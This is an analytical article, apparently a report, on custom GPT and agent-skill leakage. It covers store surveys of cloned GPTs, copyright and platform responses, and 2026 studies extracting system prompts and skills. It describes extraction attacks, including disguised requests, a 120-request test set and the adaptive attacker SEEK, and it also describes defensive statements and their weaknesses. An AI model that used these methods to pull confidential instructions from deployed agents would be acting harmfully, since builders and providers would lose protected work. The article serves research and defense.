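In a test of 50 GPTs, the gap between the originals and copies made from extracted text was small enough to be chance. Copies reconstructed from conversation did worse, and the difference was clearer in the wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the longest series of words shared in the same order fell from 0.32 to 0.21 for copies reconstructed from conversation, but only from 0.25 to 0.24 for those made from extracted text. Someone can imitate a GPT fairly well just by talking to it, but the real instructions give a closer copy.

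Some of this similarity may come from the model rather than the instructions, because almost any chatbot will give similar advice on shortening an email. Wei and Xue did not test for this. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, did compare its three replicas with other GPTs of the same kind, but only on their answers to questions about themselves, not on tasks.

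### What a copy lacks

Of the 10,000 GPTs in that survey, 7,706 were still public when the researchers tried to extract their settings. Of these, 2,638 (34%) had knowledge files and 202 (2.6%) used an outside service. At least 4,866 (63%) therefore had neither, so their instructions were most of what could be copied.

A copier can sometimes download the files too. Outside services are harder to copy. The survey obtained connection details from 81 of the 202 GPTs that used such services, but these details only describe the requests that a service accepts. The service's owner can still refuse requests from anyone without the right key. In *My GPT is copycated with the same icon and description*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant argued that only actions, which connect a GPT to outside services, give it value that others can't readily copy. The participant wrote that someone could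 imitate a GPT made of instructions and files without seeing either.

The GPT Store allows several GPTs to have the same name, so a copier can take the name as well. Ratings and conversation counts stay with the original, but they help users identify it only if it has built them up. More than 80% of GPTs had no ratings. Among GPTs in the survey with the same name and similar descriptions, conversation counts usually differed by fewer than 100, which would be little help to a user looking for the original.

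### Duplicates in the stores

Zhang and colleagues searched OpenAI's store for the names of the 10,000 GPTs. They found that 135 had one double with an identical name and description, and 21 had two. When they also counted descriptions with almost the same meaning, more than 700 GPTs had a double. Names and descriptions are public, so anyone could copy them without a leak.

The survey also compared the extracted instructions with one another. Of the GPTs tested, 91 (1.2%) had instructions with a similarity in meaning of 0.9 or more to those of another GPT, and 45 (0.6%) had a similarity of 0.95 or more. None of the matching GPTs shared a name. Some were versions made by the same builder, such as one translator for English and another for Chinese, and others came from different builders. The survey does not give the number of each.

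In weekly tests of the 500 top-ranked GPTs, an average of 14 gave responses that matched another GPT's at the 0.95 similarity level. About half of these had not revealed their instructions and matched only because they gave the same refusal or other stock reply. On March 20, 2024, for example, 17 GPTs gave the same two-sentence answer, which contained nothing about their work. On the same day, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in one category had identical instructions, which is more suspicious.

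A comparison of popular GPTs will miss a new copy that has few users. Wei and Xue's sample included less popular GPTs. They sorted the instructions into 106 groups by content, compared the GPTs within each group and removed pairs from the same builder. Of the remaining pairs, 119 scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning. Only 12 of these also scored above 0.95 on both measures of wording, and Wei and Xue treated those as identical. Ten of the 12 were no longer available in the store, for unknown reasons. The other two pairs were writing aids, one of them a pair of French spelling correctors.

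Twelve pairs among 10,000 GPTs may sound negligible, but a sample catches a pair only if it includes both GPTs. Wei and Xue drew their 10,000 from a list of 100,000. If every GPT on the list had a 10% chance of selection, the chance of selecting both members of a pair was

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The 12 pairs would then correspond to about 1,200 on the whole list, involving up to 2.4% of its GPTs. The estimate is rough because it rests on 12 pairs and the researchers sampled popular and unpopular GPTs at different rates. But it suggests that identical instructions were much more common than they appear in the sample.

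The widest search, by Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, covered 785,129 applications on six platforms. They looked first for squatting, which means giving an application a name identical or confusingly similar to that of a popular one. Their program varied the names of the 1,000 top-ranked GPTs in 14 ways, such as adding a word or a symbol. The number of matches they report ranges from 5,187 to 5,834 in different passages, and drops to 2,871 after very common names are removed. They also found 7,119 GPTs with exactly the same name as a top-ranked one, but the most repeated names were "Prompt Engineer" and "Translator", which many builders could have chosen independently. A better example of copying is a GPT called "LOGO+", whose description was identical to that of another builder's "LOGO".

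Xie and colleagues looked for clones by comparing descriptions and instructions. They counted two sets of instructions as nearly identical if changing at most 5% of the characters could turn one into the other. The last column of the table excludes exact matches.

| Platform | Applications | With identical instructions | Instructions long enough to compare | Nearly identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
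| GPT Store | 662,294 | 36 | 10,358 | 22 (0.2%) |
| FlowGPT | 34,271 | 784 | 23,906 | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Poe | 16,544 | 185 | 5,177 | 188 (3.6%) |
| Coze | 51,912 | 33 | 1,429 | 23 (1.6%) |
| Cici | 13,060 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Character.AI | 7,048 | 20 | 1,674 | 13 (0.8%) |

Xie and colleagues report 9,575 clones, but this figure depends mostly on matching descriptions, since 8,765 applications had a description identical to another's. The figure also includes originals, because the method flags both applications in a matching pair. The "clone" with 27.5 million conversations may therefore well be the one that others copied.

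The low numbers for the GPT Store don't show that copying is rare there. Xie and colleagues calculate that 0.01% of its GPTs had identical instructions, but they had usable instructions for fewer than 2% of them. They also found 7,570 GPTs with identical descriptions, but none that shared both description and instructions. If those 7,570 formed about 3,800 pairs, and the known instructions were a random selection, the researchers would have had the instructions of both GPTs for only about one pair, so they were unlikely to find full copies even if there were thousands.

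The dataset includes instructions for most applications on FlowGPT. It was collected by scraping the stores' pages, so these instructions were probably public. The many duplicates on FlowGPT suggest that a lot of copying happens without extraction.

### Whether similar text means a leak

Two builders can end up with nearly the same instructions without seeing each other's work. OpenAI's GPT Builder writes instructions from what a person describes in a chat, so two people who ask for a French spelling corrector may get much the same text. Other builders start from templates. In MindPal's public gallery, *AI agent examples and templates*, 13 of the 24 entries on the first page open by describing the model as a specialist with extensive experience or a strong background in some field. Another entry includes the stock refusal "Sorry, bro! Not possible." and a leftover placeholder, so its defensive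 statement evidently came from a template too.

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 leaked or published system prompts from 62 companies. It found that 54% of the five-word sequences in the prompt of RooCode, a programming agent, also appeared in the prompt of another agent, Cline. RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline, so this overlap doesn't suggest improper copying. The prompts of two other programming agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 for similarity in meaning but only 0.014 for shared five-word sequences. A high score for meaning is therefore weak evidence of copying, and most of Wei and Xue's 119 pairs had no stronger evidence.

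Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. Xie and colleagues show three applications with the same purpose, two of which contain the same typo. Two builders are unlikely to make the same typo independently, so the texts probably have a common source. The typo alone doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both builders copied a third.

They could have done so easily, because collections of extracted instructions were popular. Star History's *linexjlin/GPTs* tracks one that reached the top of the trending list on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in December 2023. By November 2026, about 32,000 users had bookmarked it. Another collection on GitHub offered leaked instructions as a way to get around ChatGPT's message limit or try GPTs without a paid subscription. Anyone who used it this way made a private copy, which a search of the stores would never find.

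To show that a copy came from a leak, a builder has to establish that the original instructions are older than the copy and that the copier had no other way to get them. Text that only an extraction would produce is especially good evidence. One template in MindPal's gallery opens with the standard passage that OpenAI puts before every custom GPT's instructions. Builders don't write that passage, so someone almost certainly extracted the text from a GPT. But that person could have been the GPT's builder or had the builder's permission.

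*PromptCOS* (2025) describes a watermark that builders can also add to a system prompt before publishing an application. The owner later questions a suspected copy and compares its answers with those the watermark should produce. A similarity above a set threshold counts as a sign of misuse. The check needs only the application's answers, which are normally all an outsider sees. It can link an application to the owner's text, but it does not show whether the copier extracted that text or found it in a public collection.

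None of the store surveys looked for evidence of this kind. They counted similar GPTs, but it is unknown how many of those were made from leaked instructions.

### What a copied builder can do

The best-documented dispute began shortly before the GPT Store opened. Several builders complained on OpenAI's forum that one account had published GPTs with the same names, icons and descriptions as theirs. One of them wrote in *A site is stealing and duplicating our GPTs* that the account had also copied the example questions. Becky Nagel, an executive at a media company, had a similar experience with her GPT for editing text. She told Virtualization & Cloud Review, which her company publishes, that the copiers seemed to have duplicated thousands of GPTs and that she was not sure how (*Research Assistants Lead New 'GPT Store' Offerings, but Theft Mars Debut*, 2024). Most of what the builders said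 was copied was visible to any user, so the dispute is good evidence that GPTs were copied, but not that the copiers used leaked instructions.

One builder in the first thread reported the copy to OpenAI, citing rights to the name and logo, and OpenAI removed the copy after a few days. Another builder had complained about copies of ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on, and had submitted a pending trademark application as evidence, but OpenAI refused to act. The first builder's trademark applications were apparently still pending too, so it is unclear why the outcomes differed.

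OpenAI lets users report a GPT from its page and has a separate form for trademark disputes. Neither route requires the builder to prove how the copier got the instructions. OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* form, however, requires the sender to state, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner, and many builders may have no copyright to enforce.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Copyright Office Says AI-Generated Works Based on Text Prompts Are Not Protected*, a law firm's summary, the US Copyright Office generally regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not cover, but accepts that a particularly creative prompt may contain expression of its own. A few sentences about correcting French spelling would probably not qualify for copyright, while long instructions with an invented character and original examples would have a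 better chance. Builders who let GPT Builder write their instructions may have a further difficulty because, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the Copyright Office does not think that merely supplying a prompt makes someone the author of what an AI system writes.

OpenAI's terms may also help the copier. Under the *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, the instructions are the builder's content. But anyone who shares a GPT gives its users an irrevocable, free license to copy, distribute and adapt any of that content that appears in the GPT's output. Leaked instructions appear in the output, and the clause makes no exception for text a user obtained with a disguised request. A copier could argue that the license covers the leaked instructions, though a court might disagree.

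The same terms allow OpenAI to remove any GPT at any time and for any reason, so it can take down a copy without deciding who owns the text. A builder's best option is therefore usually to complain to OpenAI and include links to both GPTs and dated evidence of which came first.

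## What the platforms promised and changed

Taking down a copy does not stop the original from leaking again, and builders expected the platforms to prevent leaks too. In an early thread on OpenAI's forum, *I am wondering if consumers/end-users of public GPTs be able to see/access*, one builder had found no consistent way to stop a GPT from revealing its instructions, but was confident that OpenAI would solve the problem because it had announced plans for a GPT economy. OpenAI has since fixed some leaks, warned builders about others and told its models to keep instructions private, but GPTs still reveal them.

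### OpenAI's early fixes and warnings

In November 2023, Yu and colleagues found one of the first flaws, which was in the interface that supplies details about OpenAI's GPTs, not in the model. The interface also gave out the names and sizes of the GPTs' knowledge files and the schemas of their actions, none of which appeared on the screen. Knowing a file's name made the file easier to ask for, and a schema helped a rival copy how a GPT used an outside service.

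The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and by the time they wrote their paper, direct requests no longer returned the data. The fix was partial, since OpenAI was still sending file IDs, types and titles to users' browsers when Shen and colleagues gathered data for *When GPT Spills the Tea* from July 2024 onward. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, had already ranked this kind of mistake, which it called excessive data exposure, third on its 2019 list for APIs.

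OpenAI first responded to the file downloads by warning builders. By November 14, 2023, four days after The Decoder reported the problem, anyone uploading a file to a GPT saw a notice that "Conversations with your GPT may include file contents" and that users could download files when Code Interpreter was on. OpenAI had not answered The Decoder's questions, so it was unclear whether the company considered the downloads a bug or a feature. It later blocked direct downloads by anyone except the builder, which suggests it had come to see them as a flaw.

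Shen and colleagues showed that this block did not cover copies of the files. OpenAI acknowledged their report but has not announced a fix, and it may never make one for custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists December 11, 2026, as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs.

On its current help page about creating GPTs, OpenAI suggests "internal content" as one kind of material to upload. It describes Code Interpreter as a tool for calculations, data analysis and charts. The page contains no warning that users may obtain a GPT's files or instructions, though the 2023 notice may still appear during an upload. Uploading internal content is sensible for a GPT that only colleagues can use, but OpenAI gives the same advice for public GPTs.

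### What OpenAI tells its models to keep private

OpenAI sets out its policy on instructions in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Under the October 27, 2025 version, people who make custom GPTs count as developers, and developers' messages are private by default. This privacy rule has the highest level of authority, above anything a developer or user writes.

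The model may share general facts, such as what it can do and which tools it has. It should not give the text of the instructions, or a paraphrase that would let someone reconstruct them. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but does not hand it over. If a user tries to extract the instructions, the model should refuse without confirming or denying anything about them.

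OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the confidentiality rules in either update, though both included small edits that the notes do not describe. The last listed change to those rules was in September 2025, when OpenAI clarified the wording.

If the models followed this policy, builders would not need defensive statements. But in late 2025, about four in five top-ranked GPTs still revealed their instructions in response to a plain request. OpenAI is training its models to treat instructions as "private by default", but it admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so builders have no guarantee that their instructions will stay private.

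OpenAI also encourages developers to mark which parts of their instructions the model may share. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant may tell customers that it cannot give refunds, but may not reveal that it was told to sound sympathetic when they complain. A builder can write such labels into a GPT's instructions so that the model at least does not have to infer what is secret.

Even a model that followed the policy perfectly would reveal something about its instructions, because OpenAI also wants it to be honest. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers. The user learns that there is a rule about units, but not its exact wording. OpenAI lets the model hide such a conflict only if the developer has explicitly marked the instructions as confidential.

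If a hidden rule bans a certain word and a user asks whether the instructions mention that word, the model should decline to answer. OpenAI permits the model to lie only as a last resort, when lying is strictly necessary to protect something explicitly marked as confidential or when the user is clearly trying to trick the model.

### Two severity ratings from six platforms

Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they found in 2026 to all six platforms, and all six acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers some recognition under their bug bounties, programs that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent recognized the risk but gave no rating. Because the published leak rates omit platform names, readers cannot tell whether Alibaba and Baidu had the leakiest applications.

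OpenAI states in its bounty policy, as Yang and colleagues quote it, that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. The researchers cite this as public policy and do not say that OpenAI sent it in reply to their report.

The reasoning makes some sense for instructions. No single line of code makes a model repeat them, and training it to refuse one request may leave it open to another. But the policy is a poor fit for most of the file leaks. The exposed file titles, the search results sent to the browser and the download control that missed copies were all faults in the software around the model. If a server sends too much data, an engineer can change it and check that the change worked.

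OWASP lists the leaking of system prompts among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Alibaba and Baidu accepted that such leaks were a security flaw before they knew how to fix them. Yang and colleagues concluded from the companies' replies that none had a standard or effective remedy.

### What only a platform can change

Every GPT in OpenAI's store runs on OpenAI's models and begins with the same opening text. GPTs with Code Interpreter on also keep their files in the same kind of workspace. A method of extracting instructions or files that works on one GPT is therefore likely to work on thousands. Shen and colleagues used one method to download original files from almost all the GPTs they tested that had Code Interpreter on.

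Because of the same uniformity, OpenAI could protect all GPTs with files, about 155,000 in July 2024, by no longer sending file titles to the browser. Builders have few ways to protect their GPTs and must do so one at a time.

| What leaks | What a builder can do | What the platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| File titles | Give the files meaningless names | Stop sending the titles |
| File text in search results | Upload decoy files, if the real ones are long | Keep the results on its servers |
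| Original files | Turn off Code Interpreter | Extend the download control to copies |
| Instructions | Add a defensive statement | Train the model, or check messages and replies |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the platform bears the greater responsibility. This is hard to dispute for files, because builders have only clumsy ways to protect them, while OpenAI could do it with ordinary engineering. Builders are still responsible for what they choose to include, such as the access key for a paid service that one builder put in the travel planner's instructions.

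Instructions are harder to protect, even for a platform. Yang and colleagues compared seven existing defenses on three small open models, using 50 real system prompts, 200 attack messages for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A separate model scored the leaks and the quality of answers to the ordinary questions from 1 to 10.

On Llama-3.1-8B, four defenses that only reworded the prompt kept answer quality between 7.1 and 7.6, but leak scores stayed between 5.6 and 7.1. Two other defenses replaced the readable instructions with learned numbers that the model could follow but not easily repeat. Both cut the leak score to 1.1, but answer quality fell to 5.3 with one and 4.4 with the other. The numbers only approximate the behavior that the text produced, so a GPT with detailed rules would lose some of those rules.

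The seventh defense checked replies for leaked text. On the other two models, it reduced the leak score to about 2.5 but blocked so many harmless replies that answer quality fell to between 4.0 and 4.5. Checking users' messages did not look promising either, because a detector designed to catch messages that hijack a model found only 38.3% of the attacks, since many read like ordinary requests.

Yang and colleagues' own defense, which draws the model's attention back to the defensive statement, preserved far more of the answer quality. It has to be trained separately for each set of instructions, which took about nine minutes on the small models. For the three million GPTs that OpenAI counted in January 2024, that comes to

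3,000,000 × 9 minutes ≈ 51 years

on one machine, or about 19 days on a thousand. A large model would probably take longer, and the platform would have to repeat the training whenever a builder edited the instructions. A large company could afford this for its most popular applications. It would still not be a complete defense, because leaks increased again when the researchers simulated an attacker who could tell which attempts came closest to the real text.

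### The case against secrecy

Some users think there is nothing to fix. In the forum thread *Revealing original instructions of a GPT*, one person reported the leaks to OpenAI as a possible bug, and others replied that instructions were not private by default. One of them wrote that custom GPTs by nature use whatever they have to help users, including the contents of their files. OpenAI's policy now contradicts these replies on instructions, but they are still good practical advice.

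OpenAI calls confidentiality useful only in some settings, such as when a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information would itself contain that information. It publishes much of its own policy and encourages developers to do the same.

Secrecy also affects users. A model that hides all its instructions will hide an order to promote the builder's own products along with an original teaching method. Users who can read the instructions can decide whether to trust the advice.

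Refusing to discuss instructions also makes a GPT less useful. Someone who asks why a GPT won't answer a question, or what it has been set up to do, may only want to use it properly. A model trained to treat such questions as attempts to copy the GPT will sometimes refuse to help these users.

These are good reasons for builders to keep secrets out of their instructions, and perhaps for platforms to let users read those instructions. But they do not excuse a platform for leaving builders unsure how well their instructions are protected. A builder who reads in the Model Spec that instructions are private by default, and finds no warning on the help page, could reasonably expect more protection than GPTs have provided. OpenAI could easily add a clear warning without first solving the technical problem.

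### Whether model makers protect their own prompts

The companies that train the models also write system prompts for their own products. They know their models better than any builder does and can change the training as well as the wording. Even so, *Just Ask*, which Zheng and colleagues published in January 2026 and revised in June, reports extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models tested. A single direct request was enough for 33 of them.

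The claim rests mainly on agreement between extractions. The researchers calculated one similarity score for repeated attempts with the same method (C_same) and another for attempts with different methods (C_diff), and counted a success if the average was at least 0.7:

(C_same + C_diff) / 2 ≥ 0.7

The two scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex were 0.846 and 0.809, so it passed with an average of 0.828. In separate tests with known prompts, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true similarity.

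Those tests used models that had a prompt to reveal. The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, and some may have had little or no hidden text. A model with no system prompt can still describe how it was trained to behave, and it will pass the test because it gives much the same description each time.

The extracted texts suggest that this happened often. Only one model, xAI's Grok, gave what looked like the actual wording of its prompt. Another 12 produced detailed rules, and the remaining 28 gave little more than a name and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless, so the good evidence covers at most 13 of the 41 models. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

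Tests on finished products are more convincing, because researchers could check some of the results. Zheng and colleagues needed no more than 15 attempts to extract text that scored 0.87 for similarity in meaning to the real prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant. The score for OpenAI's Codex CLI was 0.67. But both companies publish the source code of these tools, including the prompts. Claude Code disclosed its prompt on request, but it apparently had no instruction to keep it secret. These cases show that prompts can be extracted from leading companies' products, but they are a poor test of how well a company can hide a prompt when it tries.

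In *Just Ask*, defensive statements had only a modest effect on average, but the effect varied between companies' models. The table shows how similar in meaning the extracted text was to a known prompt, so a lower score means better protection.

| Model | No defense | Simple order | Description of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
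| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |

The simple order made little difference except on Grok, and Claude's score even rose slightly, probably by chance. So in early 2026, the model makers had no wording that worked much better than what builders were already using. Their advantage is in training, since most of the newest models that Serpa and colleagues attacked that October did not reveal the secret code, though they may have revealed other parts of the prompt.

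## Agent skills and the retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI plans to start retiring custom GPTs on December 11, 2026, which leaves it little time to fix them. Google is retiring Gems, its version of custom GPTs, in the same season. Both companies are moving builders to skills, which are packages of written instructions that an AI agent loads when a task needs them. Anyone who installs a skill on their computer can open the file and read it. A company that runs skills on its own servers may want to keep them secret, but tests in 2026 showed that agents often reveal them.

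### What happens to existing GPTs and Gems

According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the retirement of custom GPTs affects every ChatGPT plan, but the detailed dates are for Enterprise accounts, which large organizations use. Most of these accounts lost the ability to create GPTs on October 26, and personal accounts cannot create them either. Existing GPTs keep working until their retirement date. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives a later date, February 28, 2027, for organizations with an approved deferral and for accounts under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. In October, OpenAI had set that date at February 11.

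Plugins, which can combine skills with connections to outside services, are the replacement for custom GPTs. Builders may be able to move a GPT's published instructions and knowledge files into a plugin, depending on their account. Custom actions do not transfer automatically, so a builder whose GPT relies on an outside service has to set up and test a new connection. After the move, the original GPT is read-only until its retirement. People who used a public GPT are not guaranteed access to the plugin that replaces it.

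OpenAI presents the change as a way to bring instructions, reference files and connected apps together. It does not mention leaks as a reason in *Configuring actions in GPTs* or *Plugins in ChatGPT*, and moving the same text into another package probably wouldn't stop them. Retiring custom GPTs also doesn't protect text that has already leaked, since someone who copied a GPT's instructions in 2024 can put them in a plugin as easily as the builder can.

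Google's *About the transition from Gems to skills*, a help page for administrators, describes the company's equivalent change. According to the schedule in McNeal's *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (2026), skills began to reach Google's products for organizations on October 5, 2026, and the Gemini app on October 13. Siddiqui's *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills* (2026) reports that Gems on personal accounts became read-only on November 17 and will disappear on December 17. Google automatically turns a Gem's instructions and supported files into a draft skill, but audio, video and some other file types do not carry over.

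McNeal reported that Gems will lose all support in 2027. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications staff, gives March 2027 as the start of the retirement. That date is secondhand, and it fits the December removal only if it applies to work accounts.

### What a skill contains and how it loads

Much of what replaces a custom GPT still consists of written instructions. A ChatGPT plugin can contain only skills, and OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* recommends this form when instructions and existing tools are enough for the job. A GPT that had only instructions can therefore become a plugin that contains only a skill with much the same text.

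According to *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a skill usually has a name, a short description, and instructions that set out the steps of the work, the expected output and the checks to make before finishing. These are normally in a file called SKILL.md. Many skills also include templates, examples or scripts.

A custom GPT's instructions are in front of the model in every conversation, but an agent loads a skill in stages. Suppose an agent has *k* skills with short descriptions *m₁* to *mₖ*. When a user sends the message *q*, the model at first reads only the agent's general instructions *p*, the descriptions and the message:

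r = f(p + m₁ + … + mₖ + q)

If the model decides that skill *j* fits the task, the agent adds that skill's full text *sⱼ*, and the model continues from

r = f(p + m₁ + … + mₖ + q + sⱼ)

An agent with one skill for reviewing leases and another for writing invoices would load only the first when a user uploads a lease. The model cannot copy out the invoice skill before loading it, but this gives limited protection, because the user can then ask for an invoice or ask about the skill by name. Once the skill has loaded, the model can repeat its text for the same reason a custom GPT can repeat its instructions.

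Skills have also become a product. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 90,368 published skills from 9,485 publishers, with 24.3 million installations by the end of March 2026. Claw Mart, a skills marketplace, reported more than 2,000 listings and more than $100,000 in earnings for their creators. That is only about $50 per listing, so few sellers can have earned much by then. But a seller with a popular skill has reason to worry about copies.

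### Skills that users can simply read

Buyers on Claw Mart download what they buy. Anyone who has a skill's files can read SKILL.md in a text editor, so there is no need to test whether the model will leak the text. Sellers can rely on copyright or the terms of sale, but they can no longer keep the text secret from buyers.

A copied skill may also need only a few changed words to run on a different company's agent. For developers porting a plugin from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's guidance is to keep each SKILL.md with its scripts and other files, and to replace references to Claude in the instructions.

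It is less clear whether people who install a ChatGPT plugin can read the text of its skills. OpenAI tells users to review a plugin's skills before installing it, lets some users upload plugins as ZIP files, and lets administrators import them from GitHub, including from public collections. It does not promise on its help page that a skill's text will stay hidden from people who install the plugin. According to Siddiqui, Google lets people share a skill with either view or edit permission. Builders who move a GPT to either platform would be wise to assume that its users can read the instructions.

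Secrecy matters when the skill stays on a provider's server and the user sees only the agent's answers. For example, a company might charge for access to an agent that analyzes genetic data and regard the skills behind it as its main asset. In the two 2026 studies on extracting such skills by asking for them, the attacker is assumed to have the same access as an ordinary user and cannot open the files.

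### The April test on agents with known skills

Wang and colleagues published the first of these studies in April 2026. They had a language model write ten basic requests for a skill's hidden text, then made 12 versions of each, some plain and some disguised or padded with examples. This gave them

10 × 12 = 120

requests. To keep the set varied, they discarded any new request that was too similar in meaning to an earlier one and generated another in its place. They ran their tests across three commercial agent architectures and five language models.

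They scored the replies with four measures: an exact match, the longest series of words shared with the real skill, similarity in meaning, and a language model's rating of how much had leaked. Several measures make sense for a long set of instructions because each can be misleading on its own.

Wang and colleagues concluded that attackers can often extract skills easily. Adding a defensive statement or repeating the trusted instructions after the user's message gave limited protection. They then built three defenses, which inspect the request, strengthen the model's context and filter the reply. These reduced leakage substantially, but the researchers still considered them insufficient because an attacker can easily try many times and needs to succeed only once.

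A calculation shows why. If a defense cut the chance of success to 1% per request and every request were independent, the chance that at least one of the 120 would work would be

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70

In practice the chance would probably be lower, because the requests are not independent. But an attacker may still extract the skill in an afternoon, even if the provider reports a 99% success rate for its defense.

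Wang and colleagues used public skills that they had installed in general-purpose agents, according to a later paper, *SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). They could therefore check their results against the original text, which most researchers studying custom GPTs never had. But these were test installations, and no owner had tried to protect the skills. However, Wang and colleagues prepared their requests in advance and did not adapt them to the replies, so a patient attacker might have done better.

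### The October test on science agents

Gui and colleagues tested whether providers protect their own skills any better. Their study, published in October 2026, covered 40 skills built into eight science agents, which plan analyses, choose tools and carry out research tasks. Providers of such agents sell expertise as a service, so they have a strong reason to guard it. Five of the platforms were open-source (ClawBio, OpenScience, EvoScientist, SpatialAgent and Virtual-Lab) and three were closed (SciencePal, Biomni and OmicOS).

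The researchers tested each platform with a single direct request, then a fixed combination of strategies, and finally up to 20 rounds in which a program chose its next strategy based on how well earlier ones had worked.

| Result | Platforms, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| At least one skill leaked | 8 |
| Every tested skill leaked after one direct request | 4 |
| At least 83.3% of the tested skills leaked over repeated rounds | 7 |

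The first row is the least informative, because a platform with several skills has several chances to leak one. If each skill independently had a 30% chance of leaking, a platform with five skills would leak at least one 83% of the time. The other two rows are much stronger evidence that the protection was weak.

Still, 40 skills on eight platforms is an average of five each. If a platform had six skills and all six leaked, the 95% interval for its true leak rate would extend down to 54%. The platforms were also not fully independent, because the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Pro on every open-source platform that allowed a choice of model. A weakness in that model could have raised the leak rate on several platforms at once.

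For the open-source platforms, Gui and colleagues took the real text from the platform's own files and scored each reply as

S = (L + C + J) / 3

where *L* is based on the longest shared series of words, *C* is similarity in meaning and *J* is a language model's judgment of the leak. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a success. A paraphrase with little of the original wording could pass, for example with *L* at 0.3 and the other two at 0.9. That is a reasonable standard for a skill, since a rival wants the procedure and has little use for the exact sentences, but it is looser than a test for word-for-word copying.

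On the closed platforms, the researchers had no original text to compare the answers with, so they repeated each attack in separate conversations and measured how similar the answers were. An agent that always refuses also gives similar answers, so they added a confidence score from a follow-up question where the platform allowed one. They counted an attack as successful only if the confidence score was above 0.6 and the average of the confidence and similarity scores was at least 0.7. An agent that invents the same plausible procedure each time and scores high on confidence could still pass.

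Gui and colleagues could verify the leaks only on the open-source platforms, where anyone can already read the skills in the published code. On the closed platforms, where the skills were actually secret, they had to rely on consistency. The study is therefore convincing evidence that science agents fail to withhold text they have loaded, but slightly weaker evidence that paying customers can get the text of private skills from live services.

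### An attacker that learns from the replies

Gui and colleagues also built an attacking agent, SEEK, to test platforms that resist simpler requests. It records what the target has revealed and saves approaches that seem reusable, so each round starts with more information than the last. This requires no change to the underlying model.

SEEK succeeded on all 12 skills tested on SpatialAgent and Biomni. Compared with the earlier program that chose among fixed strategies, it reduced the average number of rounds before the first success by 31.8% on SpatialAgent and 38.2% on Biomni. This reduction matters little for a skill that leaks anyway. The successes on Biomni again depend on consistency because that platform is closed.

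In OpenScience, the researchers tested a confidentiality policy on six skills. The policy stopped all three of the simpler methods, but SEEK still extracted one skill. One in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, so it is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work. But it does show, as hand-refined requests had for custom GPTs, that a provider cannot treat a policy as secure just because it has blocked a fixed list of attacks.

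### What counts as a leak when the target is a package

The custom GPT tests mostly counted applications. A skill is harder to score because it is a folder whose parts can leak independently.

| | Most custom GPT tests | Wang and colleagues | Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | The builder's instructions | The SKILL.md file | The protected text of a skill |
| Where the target ran | A live public store | Test installations of public skills | Five open-source platforms and three closed ones |
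| Original text available | Rarely | Yes | Only for the open-source platforms |
| How the researchers judged success | Mostly from the reply itself | Four measures of leakage | A combined score of at least 0.7 |

Wang and colleagues treat SKILL.md as the most valuable file to copy because its workflow contains the author's expertise, and they think a copier can usually replace the scripts and reference material. This seems right for a skill that tells an agent how to edit a press release. It is less convincing for a skill built around a carefully tested script or a private dataset, because someone could obtain all of SKILL.md and still be unable to do the job. For such skills, a leak rate for SKILL.md files could overstate the owner's loss.

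Roughly nine in ten GPTs leaked in the largest store tests, but that figure is a poor guide to the rate for skills. Those tests sampled thousands of applications built by strangers, while the skill studies used a small number of targets chosen by the researchers. None of the eight platforms that Gui and colleagues studied was ChatGPT or Gemini, so their results do not show how well the plugins and skills that replace custom GPTs and Gems will keep their contents private.

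Unlike builders of custom GPTs, providers of server-side skills run the agent themselves, so they can use defenses, such as filtering replies, that only a platform could add to a GPT. They can also put a valuable calculation in a separate program that returns only the result, so the model never has the code to reveal.

But a filter on replies may interfere with the skill's ordinary work. If a skill contains a template for a report, a correct report will closely resemble part of the skill, so a strict filter would block the report the customer paid for. Loosening the filter to let reports through might also let an attacker collect the template and everything around it.

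### Rebuilding a skill from its work

According to Gui and colleagues, studies from July and August 2026 infer a skill's instructions, or reconstruct its ability to solve tasks, from the steps an agent visibly takes, without asking for the hidden text. Wei and Xue had done something similar when they rebuilt some of the most resistant custom GPTs from conversation alone.

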